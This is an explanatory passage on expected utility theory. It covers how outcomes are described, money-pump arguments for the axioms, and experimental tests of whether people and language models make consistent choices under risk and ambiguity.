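Suppose that getting nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 is a separate outcome from plain nothing. Let each dollar be worth one unit, plain nothing 0, and nothing after turning down the sure $3,000 −2,000. The 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is then worth 0.8 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 2,000 = 2,800, which is less than 3,000. In the other pair neither option is a sure thing, so there is none to turn down, and the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth 800, more than the 750 for the 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Both common preferences are now consistent with maximising expected utility.

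Koch and colleagues use a more systematic version, from David Bell's 1982 work on regret. An outcome records what the person won, y, and what the other option would have paid, z, and its utility is

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)).

The exponential term gives a small bonus for doing better than the alternative and a fast-growing penalty for doing worse. If the two lotteries are independent, λ = 0.003 produces the common preferences. But winning nothing when the other option would have paid $3,000 is then as bad as losing about $8,100. Even the better of the two long shots is worth about −$820, so such a person would rather not be offered a free ticket. Slightly smaller values of λ also work, but all of them make missing out on $4,000 worse than losing $10,000. The axioms allow regrets of this size, but an experimenter could check whether anybody has them. A finer description of outcomes can therefore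 have testable consequences if we hold it fixed and look at other choices.

We can also easily construct a description that has no such consequences. For any finite list of lotteries and any ranking of them, however strange, we can give each lottery a score that reproduces the ranking. We then describe each prize as "this prize, won in this lottery" and set the prize's utility equal to that lottery's score. Every prize in a lottery now has the same utility, so the lottery's expected utility is its score. (Pettigrew's revised utilities also belong to prizes in particular lotteries, and are a less crude version of this.) If the agent's choices cycle, we can add the rejected alternative to the description as well.

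Completeness is only partly like the other axioms here, because an agent with a preferential gap lacks a judgement about how two options compare, and describing the outcomes more finely can't provide one.

### Broome's answer and its cost

James Dreier, in the chapter with the example of Liz, worries that such fine descriptions make the axioms trivial. He points out that no behaviour could then reveal intransitive preferences. If a woman picks X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday, one can always insist that the Y she rejected on Monday and the Y she picked on Tuesday were different outcomes, because she was offered them on different days and with different alternatives.

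Broome had already raised this problem in *Weighing Goods*. He proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He treats this as essentially equivalent to a rule that allows any distinction between outcomes but requires indifference where the agent has no good reason for a preference.

Some cases are easy. In Amartya Sen's example, a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and a small apple over a big one. Taking the big apple and leaving the host a small one is rude, so the guest has a good reason to treat it as a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving an orange. Herb seems to have no such reason, because he wants only returns and Volkswagen's being on the list doesn't affect Fiat's.

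Maurice's case is harder. According to Filipović, Broome would let Maurice treat his two ways of staying at home as different outcomes if it really is cowardly to stay at home when one could go mountaineering. Mamou, however, takes Broome's principle to imply that they are the same outcome. Filipović also imagines Maurice having a different reason, that he would spend the weekend watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly if he had just refused to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to distinguish the outcomes, it's hard to explain why Herb's hatred is not. If it isn't, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that obviously matters to him.

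These are questions about which preferences are reasonable, and representation theorems appealed to many people because they seemed to avoid such questions. Moderate Humeanism is the view that no preference is irrational by itself, and that rationality only rules out inconsistent combinations. Broome thinks this position is unstable. A Humean can't accept his principle, because it forbids some preferences individually. But without some such principle, she "will have to accept that rationality does not constrain practical preferences" (Broome 1993, *Can a Humean be moderate?*). Practical preferences are preferences between options that someone could actually face.

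Broome's answer seems right for cases like Herb's. It requires a substantive view about which distinctions are reasonable, which is acceptable there because hardly anyone would defend Herb's distinction. But no representation theorem supplies such a view, so an argument that relies on Broome's answer can no longer claim that the theorem alone shows an agent to be irrational. Someone who rejects the view can accept the proof and still deny that the agent has violated an axiom.

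Dreier tried to avoid this problem in 1996 by asking about choices that nobody could offer. Transitivity requires Maurice to prefer "home, when Rome was on offer" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering were on offer, staying home would mean turning down mountaineering, not Rome. But he can imagine the choice with the cowardice removed. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive. Filipović objects that Herb can pass this test too, since he only has to add the imaginary preferences that his feelings suggest.

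Mamou argues instead that decision theory assumes the description includes everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions are acceptable. Filipović replies that Volkswagen's presence is very relevant to Herb, so the assumption alone excludes no descriptions. He would rather stop refining outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only in some settings.

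Imaginary choices are also a problem for measuring utility. To find Maurice's VNM utility for Rome, we would have to offer him a choice between Rome and a gamble on his best and worst outcomes, which are both ways of staying at home. But if he chose the gamble, he would have turned down Rome whichever prize he got, so he could not receive his worst outcome as described. His choices can therefore support the ranking, but the equal spacing of 3, 2, 1 and 0 is meaningless.

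### A utility function for any policy

Rohin Shah applies the same idea to everything an agent does. His agent acts in discrete steps. A history is the complete record of what it has observed and done so far, and a policy specifies an action for every possible history. For any policy at all, Shah defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility is the sum of these scores over all steps. An agent that follows the policy scores 1, the maximum, at every step however the environment responds, so adding uncertainty makes no difference. By this standard, a robot that only twitches in a fixed pattern maximises expected utility.

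A commenter pointed out that the construction needs a correction, because an agent's actions may affect how many steps there are. Suppose a robot can run for at most ten steps. Its policy is to wait at step 1, switch itself off at step 2, and wait at every later step if it is still running. Following the policy scores 1 + 1 = 2 points, because no steps remain once the robot is off. A robot that waits at step 2 instead scores nothing for that step but can score eight more points by waiting at the remaining steps, for a total of 1 + 0 + 8 = 9, so the policy does not maximise U.

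The correction gives the agent 0 at every step after it departs from the policy. With this change, the robot that fails to switch itself off earns 1 point in total, and the original policy is optimal again. Shah agreed and explained that he had assumed an endless series of steps, in which case both versions work.

The commenter had co-written the paper that Shah cites for an earlier version. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wanted to show that some reward function would make an agent behave as its user intends. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves well. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. They call this example trivial, then ask whether a system could learn such a function from a reasonable amount of data.

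Shah's U copies the behaviour it describes, so nobody can write it down without already knowing what the agent would do. Suppose an agent has two possible actions at each of ten steps and nothing to observe. Its policy lists an action for each of 1,023 histories, while U lists a number for each of 2,046 combinations of history and action. U is twice as long as the policy, so unlike a VNM utility function, it doesn't compress the agent's behaviour.

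### What gives the axioms content again

The natural reply to Shah is that interesting claims about utility maximisation concern utility over something more specific than complete histories. *A simple toy coherence theorem* makes this reply and defines utility over the state of the world at some later time.

The argument that a robot which always stays put must value every room equally depends on behaviour in situations that may never arise. If the robot starts one morning in the kitchen and stays there, its behaviour is consistent with preferring the kitchen. That preference conflicts with its behaviour only when we add that it would have stayed in the hall if it had started there. An observer could learn this by testing the robot many times or by reading its program, but not by watching it for a single morning.

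One of Shah's critics argues that this kind of knowledge weakens his point even when outcomes are complete histories, and Shah agrees that it keeps the claim of utility maximisation from being vacuous. Shah seems to concede too much here. His construction already uses the whole policy, including what the agent would do after histories that never occur. Two complete histories that differ because of the agent's choice separate at a single point, so the agent never faces the choice between them in another situation, where it could choose differently. Unrealised behaviour can reveal a conflict only if the same outcomes are available in several situations, which requires describing outcomes in less detail than a complete history.

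Restricting outcomes to the final state is not always enough either, because the state may contain a record of the past. If the robot keeps a log of where it started, "in the kitchen, having started in the kitchen" and "in the kitchen, having started in the hall" are different final states. Staying put is then the best policy for a robot that values ending the morning where it began. A commenter on the post raises the more general objection that any system optimises something under a suitable description of its effects.

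Koch and colleagues show what it takes to state a restriction explicitly. In one of their examples, three lotteries each pay one of three amounts with equal probability:

- a pays 2, 4 or 9
- b pays 1, 6 or 8
- c pays 3, 5 or 7

If a person cares only about winning more than the rejected option would have paid, they prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, because the preferred lottery in each pair has a 5/9 chance of paying more. The cycle disappears if an outcome includes what the rejected lottery would have paid. To exclude such preferences, Koch and colleagues add an axiom that requires indifference between two prospects if the agent takes the same action in both and the chances of what actually happens are the same, whatever would have happened otherwise. Together with the VNM axioms, this makes utility depend only on the action and its actual result. The axiom also rules out Bell's regret,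 so anyone who wants it has to argue that regret should not count.

### Fix the outcomes before looking at the choices

Someone who wants to test an agent against the axioms should first list the outcomes. Andrews recommends something close to this for language models. The tester writes the formal choice problem, then describes it in several different ways. If the model's answers conflict, the tester counts this as a violation rather than reclassifying each wording as a new outcome. Andrews would also give the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that a model's answers in different roles ought to agree.

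A list of outcomes written in advance can still be wrong. If it contains only home, Rome and mountaineering, Maurice fails the test, but perhaps only because the list omits cowardice. It is fair to add cowardice afterwards, as long as the new list is then tested against new choices. For instance, if Maurice climbed a mountain last week and no longer thinks staying at home would be cowardly, he should now prefer it to mountaineering. If he still chooses mountaineering, cowardice was probably not the explanation, and whoever proposed it should have to name another choice that could count against the new list before splitting the outcomes again.

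## Testing whether people and language models satisfy the axioms

Even after settling on a list of outcomes, a tester has only a limited number of answers, while the axioms concern every option the agent could rank. Andrews therefore recommends checks that work on finite records of choices. Each check uses an exact condition that a record meets if and only if beliefs or utilities of a certain kind fit it, so an agent that passes cannot fail any further test of the same theory on the same answers. Each check also measures the size of a failure, which matters because almost everyone fails at least slightly when asked enough questions.

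### Three exact checks

The simplest test is whether stated probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a language model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and a dry day a probability of 0.5. At those odds it should pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets together cost $1.10 and return $1 whatever the weather, so the model is certain to lose 10 cents. De Finetti proved that stated probabilities fit some probability function exactly when no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Andrews measures the failure by the largest guaranteed loss per dollar at stake, which is 5 cents here because the 10-cent loss is spread over two $1 tickets.

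For purchases, the condition comes from Afriat's theorem. The shopper who contradicted herself on Monday and Tuesday spent $9 each day, when the other day's basket would have cost $6. Suppose we count a basket as one she could have bought only if it cost less than some fraction of what she spent. The contradiction disappears once that fraction falls to two thirds. Economists call this fraction the critical cost efficiency index, and often interpret the remaining third as the share of her budget that she wasted, although Andrews notes that this interpretation is disputed. The index can miss a contradiction when two baskets cost exactly the same, which almost never happens if the tester draws prices at random.

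An agent could pass both checks and still fail to combine its beliefs and utilities properly. In 2015, the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the condition that tests for this failure. Suppose a model can buy one security that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it stays dry. When the rain security costs $2 and the dry one $1, it buys two of the first and one of the second. Later, with more money to spend and the prices swapped, it buys ten rain securities and twenty dry ones. Its purchases pass Afriat's check, because it could not have afforded the later portfolio on the first occasion. But when one security costs twice as much as the other, an expected utility maximiser who doesn't seek risk buys more of the expensive one only if it thinks that outcome at least twice as likely. No single belief about the chance of rain fits both purchases, because the model would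 have to think rain at least twice as likely as dry weather on the first occasion and at most half as likely on the second.

Andrews measures this failure by ignoring differences between payoffs unless they are large enough. In the example, the contradiction disappears only if we ignore all differences up to a factor of two.

Andrews insists that passing any of these checks does not restrict which goal fits the model's choices. A model would pass if it always spent its whole budget on the rain security, because someone almost certain of rain would do the same. If a developer trained a model until all three measures were zero, some beliefs and some utility function would fit its answers, but the training would not have selected for good ones. Andrews therefore offers the checks as a supplement to other ways of evaluating and training models.

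Passing also means little if the test was hard to fail. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had an average efficiency index above 0.997 for choices about risk, time, food and sharing money. That is higher than people score in similar experiments, but the study used only two goods and relatively few budgets. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had run Echenique and Saito's test on a language model.

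### How often people fail

The choices Kahneman and Tversky offered involving prizes of $3,000 and $4,000 illustrate the common-ratio pattern, in which people switch preference when the chances of both prizes shrink in the same proportion. In their 1979 experiment with hypothetical prizes, 80 per cent of 95 people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. At least 45 per cent must therefore have made both choices, and no utility function fits both.

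Some of this could be error. The chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so for an expected utility maximiser the difference in expected utility between the options is also a quarter as large. People probably answer less reliably when options are close. If everyone had the same utilities, such errors would pull the second result towards an even split but not past it. But people's utilities differ, so it is better to collect many choices from each person.

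Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ever since Ellsberg*, with data on 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three securities at varying prices. Each security paid out in one of three states. As with Ellsberg's urn, participants knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but knew only that the other two probabilities added up to 2/3.

Only 20 of the 154 participants (13.0 per cent) made choices that fit any increasing utility function over portfolios. Nobody's choices exactly fit expected utility with equal probabilities for the three states, and allowing unequal probabilities made little difference. But many of the failures were small. For 28.6 per cent of the participants, the efficiency index for expected utility was above 0.9, which means shrinking their budgets by less than 10 per cent would remove every contradiction.

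Unknown probabilities were not the main cause. When Dembo and colleagues ran a matching experiment with all three probabilities known, people's choices fit expected utility about equally well. But not knowing the probabilities did affect which alternative theory described people best. A rule that mixes the worst-case and best-case expected utilities fit best for 42.9 per cent of participants, while a rule like Rhoda's, which uses a single probability function but need not average utilities, fit better for 44.8 per cent. If we use the better of the two rules for each person, the share with an index above 0.9 rises from 28.6 to 50.0 per cent. Some improvement is automatic, since expected utility is a special case of both rules.

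The data came from *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (2014), whose statistical analysis could not reject subjective expected utility for a majority of the same kind of subjects. This is compatible with nobody passing the exact test, because a statistical analysis allows for random errors around a formula, whereas a single slip is enough to fail an exact test. "Nobody satisfies the axioms" and "most people are roughly expected utility maximisers" can therefore both be fair summaries of one experiment, and anyone who cites either in an argument should say how large a failure would have to be to affect that argument.

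### Do people want to satisfy the axioms?

Savage changed his own Allais choices after thinking about them. To find out whether others would do the same, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first offered people general rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Six of the rules were standard axioms, including transitivity and independence. If someone accepted transitivity, for example, and chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters could apply the rule and choose A over C for them.

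About 85 per cent of people accepted any given axiom, but only about 10 per cent accepted the opposite rules, so they were not just agreeing to everything. According to an appendix by Nielsen and Rehbeck, 60.0 per cent accepted all six axioms. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 110. Yet people who accepted an axiom later violated it about as often as those who hadn't accepted it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their own choices, and let them change either, both or neither. In 47 per cent of cases people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom, and in 13 per cent they gave up the axiom. In just over a third they kept both the axiom and the conflicting choices.

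This is reasonable evidence that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but it is weaker evidence about independence. The 47 per cent is an average over six axioms, including one that hardly anyone would defend violating, which only requires preferring a lottery that offers better chances of larger prizes. In a shorter online experiment on independence alone, people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to bring their choices into line with the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this analysis only suggestive, but it counts somewhat against the idea that people revise because they have understood something. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that experiments of this kind involve "some sort of 'education' or 'preaching'", and people who have just accepted a principle may revise their choices just to look consistent.

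The cases in which people kept both the axiom and the choice that violated it are also hard to interpret. A person may think independence is a good rule in general and still want an exception for a guaranteed prize. If so, her acceptance of the axiom doesn't show that her choice was a mistake.

### Rankings of outcomes in language models

Most studies of language models' preferences test only whether a model ranks outcomes consistently. In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked them to pick the one they would prefer. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the triples of outcomes tested formed a preference cycle. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples.

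Mazeika and colleagues required the models to answer A or B, so a model could not reveal a preferential gap by refusing to choose. They took decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but someone with no preference between law and music might always say "law" when forced to answer.

The results of Mazeika and colleagues also illustrate Andrews's point about goals. They fitted utilities to the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States by those utilities. Such a valuation is not made acceptable by the consistency of the model's answers.

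Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models respond consistently when an outcome improves. They used Mazeika's list to make 100 series of statements, each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passes a comparison if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. This is again a test of ranking, with no gambles. The paper, from June 2026, includes GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest models in any of the studies here.

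| Model | Comparisons passed, reasoning off | Comparisons passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average across all 16 configurations was 59.5 per cent. Reasoning before answering usually helped, but it made GLM-4.5 worse. Larger models did not reliably do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. They were inconsistent only when they compared the versions with something else.

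Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models are. Their evidence supports this, but the pass rates don't measure how often preferences are intransitive, because a model can fail a comparison with transitive preferences. Suppose a model picks version 4 over some other statement 90 per cent of the time, and version 5 only 70 per cent of the time. It fails the comparison, but it usually prefers both versions to the other statement, so its usual preferences contain no cycle. A brief dip in the choice rate anywhere in the seven versions also makes the model fail. Ajayi and colleagues fitted the closest curve that never falls, and it matched the choice rates well, with an average R² of 0.93.

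The test is also lenient, because a model passes if its choice rate never changes. Claude Opus 4.6, which has the highest score, had unusually flat curves. It may have preferred one topic to another so strongly that no version of either could change its choice, which is coherent. But a preferential gap should produce a flat curve near 50 per cent, and the test would count that as a pass too.

### How averaging can create a ranking

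Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, also tested only rankings. Between January and April 2026, they gave five models, all with reasoning off, pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and had them pick the worse one. Each described a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, making 12 sets of 21 choices.

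In 36 of the 60 sets, the options the model favoured in each pair fit a single ranking of the principles. Only 8 sets met a stricter standard, which also required the model to favour one option in every pair with a probability of at least 90 per cent. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets meeting the weaker standard and 6 the stricter one.

The models' choices fit a ranking in 36 out of 60 sets, far more than chance would produce. If a model chose by coin toss, only about one set in 400 would fit. But the rankings are weak evidence of moral views, because reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 cases.

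When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choice probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had tidy and very similar rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the model's ranking in any individual set.

Averaging a model's choices over presentation orders can hide cycles in its preferences. Suppose that in one order a model favours A over B and B over C, each with probability 0.9, and C over A with probability 0.6. With the order reversed, it favours A over C with probability 0.9, and C over B and B over A, each with probability 0.6. Its preferences form a cycle in both orders. But averaging the two gives a probability of 0.65 for each of A over B, B over C and A over C, which looks like a consistent ranking.

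Mazeika and colleagues also average over the two orders in which a pair of options can be presented, so a model that always picks the first option is recorded as indifferent. This is a sensible way to remove order effects, but the resulting utility function describes an average that may not match the model's answers in any actual conversation.

### A scale made from noise

Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models' utilities come closer to satisfying the expected utility formula. This tests something other than the VNM axioms because of where the utilities come from.

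Since a ranking alone can't determine the spacing between outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues get it from how reliably a model chooses. They treat the utility of each outcome as varying randomly from one question to the next, with an average μ and a variance σ², and fit these numbers to the observed frequencies using

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the variances of any two outcomes add up to 1. If a model picks x over y 84 per cent of the time, their average utilities are then one unit apart, and if it picks x 98 per cent of the time, they are about two units apart. Savage's boy with the pony and the two bicycles is a problem for this kind of measurement.

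To test the formula, Mazeika and colleagues used each model's choices between lotteries and other options to place the lotteries on the same scale as their prizes. They then compared each lottery's position with the average position of its prizes, weighted by probability. The gap was smaller for more capable models.

In effect, this compares a scale based on reliability with one based on gambles, and the VNM axioms don't require the two to agree. Suppose an agent's choices between gambles fit utilities of 0, 0.25 and 1 for C, B and A, but its reliability depends on the square roots of these numbers, which are 0, 0.5 and 1. A coin toss between A and C has a VNM utility of 0.5, so its position on the reliability scale is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, while the average position of A and C is 0.5. Mazeika's test would report an error of 0.21, even though the agent satisfies every axiom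 except when it occasionally slips.

If every lottery's position were exactly the average of its prizes' positions, ranking options by position would be the same as ranking them by expected utility, and the model's usual choices would satisfy the axioms. So the trend is some evidence that larger models come closer to maximising expected utility, although a poor match between these positions would not have been evidence against it.

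The method also works less well as models become more decisive. If a model always picks the outcome it ranks higher, its choice frequencies reveal only the order of the outcomes, and the spacing between their utilities has to come from the fitting procedure's assumptions. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more decisive, so this problem affects the models that people most want to measure.

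### Attitudes to risk in language models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., January 2026) tested language models on all four VNM axioms. The models, which included Qwen3-4B and other small open models, satisfied the axioms more often when they could reason before answering.

The prompts for completeness and transitivity mostly let the model choose by its own preferences, but those for continuity and independence told it to maximise its monetary gain. One continuity question offered $20 for sure or a gamble between $30 and $10, at various odds. A model that follows the instruction should switch to the gamble when the chance of $30 passes 50 per cent. Switching there shows that the model has calculated an average correctly, but tells us nothing about its own attitude to risk. So the study tests rankings properly, but its tests of continuity and independence mainly measure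 arithmetic and instruction-following.

In a separate set of gambles, Tak and colleagues gave no such goal. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B chose almost exactly by average payoff, so it was close to risk neutral. These results do concern attitudes to risk, but the model's attitude was easy to change. When prompted to act afraid, it almost never gambled, though its score on the axiom tests fell only modestly.

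Tak and colleagues also report near-complete ambiguity aversion in Qwen3-4B, which nearly always preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with an unknown mixture. But in the prompt they print, only red wins, so an expected utility maximiser who suspects that the unknown urn is less than half red would make the same choice. To violate Savage's axioms, the model would also have to prefer the known urn when black wins.

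It isn't always clear what these answers express. In one printed example, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent", because it can't receive money, and then chose the $30.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026), Buchanan and Foster studied 12 models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose between investments given each one's average return and standard deviation, which tests both how they rank investments and their attitudes to risk. The rankings were mostly consistent, with transitivity scores from 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a perfect 1.

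To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a return of r per cent has the utility r − βr². The expected utility of an investment with average return μ and standard deviation σ is then

μ − β(σ² + μ²).

A positive β means that the model is averse to risk, and β was positive for all 12 models, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. This range is large enough to change which investments a model prefers. A model with β = 0.003 would prefer an investment with an average return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 to one with an average return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, while a model with β = 0.011 would prefer the second. The formula is only an approximation. At the highest estimate of β, it implies that a return of about 44 per cent is better than any higher return, which can't be an accurate description of the model's preferences.

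Buchanan and Foster also found that adding a clearly inferior third investment changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two over the other. They call this a violation of the "independence of irrelevant alternatives". That condition concerns adding options to a menu and is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries. The study assumes the expected utility form and does not test the independence axiom.

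Their last experiment is the most direct evidence for Andrews's point. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, one to be almost risk neutral (β = 0.0001) and the other to be clearly risk averse (β = 0.0045). On new questions, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456, and the transitivity scores were 1 and 0.958. Both copies ranked investments about as consistently as the original model, although their risk preferences were quite different.

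## Asking whether an agent must satisfy the axioms

Most people violate the axioms at least slightly, and so do language models. Representation theorems can't settle whether this is a fault, because they contain nothing about trades or losses.

The claim that an agent that violates the axioms loses something comes from separate arguments, most of which use money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. These arguments need assumptions about how an agent makes a series of choices, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

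### Paying to keep your own job

In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described a Mr S., who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) retells the story with a department head who sells him each preferred job in turn. After three trades at $25 each, he is back in the assistant professorship he started with and $75 poorer.

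Mr S. can escape this if he knows the offers in advance. Suppose he starts as a full professor, and the head will offer him the assistant professorship, then the associate one, and then the full one again for $25. He would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave him a full professor who has paid $25. He would rather stay an assistant professor, so he accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing. Reasoning from the last choice back to the first is called backward induction.

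Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all the VNM axioms with arguments of this kind, and uses a pump that works on people with foresight. Mr S. is a full professor and knows that the head will make these offers in order, stopping as soon as he accepts one:

1. pay $25 and stay a full professor
2. become an associate professor
3. become an assistant professor

He would accept the third offer, so refusing the second would make him an assistant professor. He prefers to be an associate professor, so he would accept the second. Refusing the first would therefore make him an associate professor, and he would rather pay the $25 to keep his current job, which he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. If a penny never changes his preferences, a longer series of offers can extract over $1,000,000 from him.

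The argument assumes that Mr S. will pay something for what he prefers, and that he makes each choice based only on what he can still get. It also assumes that he trusts himself to choose rationally later, though it doesn't matter what he would do after a mistake, because he accepts the first offer. Gustafsson also assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free, and that preferences that force this in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

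That last assumption is reasonable in an argument about rationality, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what an agent will actually lose. If Mr S. never meets such a department head, he loses nothing by his preferences. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, accepted the same point about a similar argument concerning bets. He wrote that there "aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", but that anyone they could exploit holds contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

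Gustafsson had earlier suggested an argument without trades. If Mr S. must pick one of the three jobs, he will prefer another to whichever he picks. Levy objects that preferences between pairs needn't determine a choice among three options. Maurice, who ranks home, Rome and mountaineering in a cycle, could happily choose Rome when all three are available.

Another gap is that transitivity can fail without a cycle of strict preferences, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so is indifferent within each pair, but prefers three lumps to one. Small prices turn this into a cycle of strict preferences. She prefers three lumps for 2 cents to one lump for free, one lump for free to two lumps for 1 cent, and two lumps for 1 cent to three lumps for 2 cents.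 This works only if a cent always breaks a tie, which is itself part of what transitivity requires. Gustafsson therefore also gives a derivation that relies on gambles instead.

### A switch and a lock

A money pump against an agent that violates independence needs a chance event. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes such a pump for a simplified version of Allais's choices. The agent prefers a sure $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million.

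A coin toss will decide whether the agent gets nothing or plays for a prize. The prize depends on a switch, which starts at A. At A the prize is a certain $1 million, and at B it is a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Before the toss, A gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B gives it a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. The agent prefers B, so it pays a penny to move the switch there. If it wins the toss, it prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

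Again, an agent with foresight avoids the loss, because it won't pay to move the switch if it expects to move it back. *Money-Pump Arguments* has a version that works even against an agent with foresight. Suppose the switch starts at B, and the agent can pay a dollar before the toss to lock it there. Without the lock, the agent would move the switch to A after a lucky toss, so leaving it unlocked amounts to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The agent prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, even with a dollar deducted, so it pays for the lock, though it could have had the same chance for free by leaving the switch alone.

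The price can be much higher than a dollar. Rhoda, who values every dollar equally but weights each improvement by the square of its probability, holds a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, a second toss decides between $0 and $100. The ticket gives her a 75 per cent chance of $100, which is worth $56.25 to her. But she knows that after heads somebody will offer her $26 in place of the second toss, and that she will accept, because the toss is then worth only $25 to her. This makes her ticket an even chance of $26 or $100, which is worth $26 + 0.25 × $74 = $44.50 to her. She would therefore pay up to $11.75 to prevent the offer.

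Agents with preferences like Ellsberg's have a similar problem. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* that, under very general conditions, any agent that cares about ambiguity is open to a money pump.

The money-pump argument for independence applies only to agents whose preference between two lotteries reverses when each is mixed with a third. The VNM theorem also requires that mixing never turn a strict preference into indifference. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, defending a version of independence strong enough for the theorem requires notably stronger assumptions. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, these include completeness and transitivity. For continuity, the book offers only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates continuity by giving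 absolute priority to avoiding a loss will pay the same fixed fee to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of that loss as to remove a larger one. This may be strange, but the agent does have the risk removed in return for the fee.

### Sticking to a plan

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a way out called resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even at points where it would have chosen differently without a plan. A resolute Mr S. refuses all three offers and keeps his professorship, and a resolute Rhoda turns down the $26 after heads, so neither of them pays anything.

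*On The Independence Axiom*, a blog post from March 2026, uses this to argue that rational agents may violate independence. It starts from a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who derived independence from the conditions that agents follow through on their plans and that they consider only what is still possible at each point. A resolute agent meets only the first condition. The post also claims that agents who merely foresee their later choices are safe from money pumps, though it grants that they may settle for a dominated plan, one that is worse than another available plan. But Rhoda would pay up to $11.75 because she foresees her later choice perfectly.

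*Money-Pump Arguments* considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. After heads, Rhoda prefers the $26 to the toss, so she acts against her own preference if she refuses the money. If adopting the plan changed her preference, she avoided the loss only by giving up the preferences she was trying to defend. She might instead care about keeping to her plan for its own sake. But the plan was attractive because the coin might land tails, and that possibility is gone. Gustafsson compares caring about it to caring about a sunk cost. The blog post's answer is that people do the same whenever they honour a commitment that has become burdensome.

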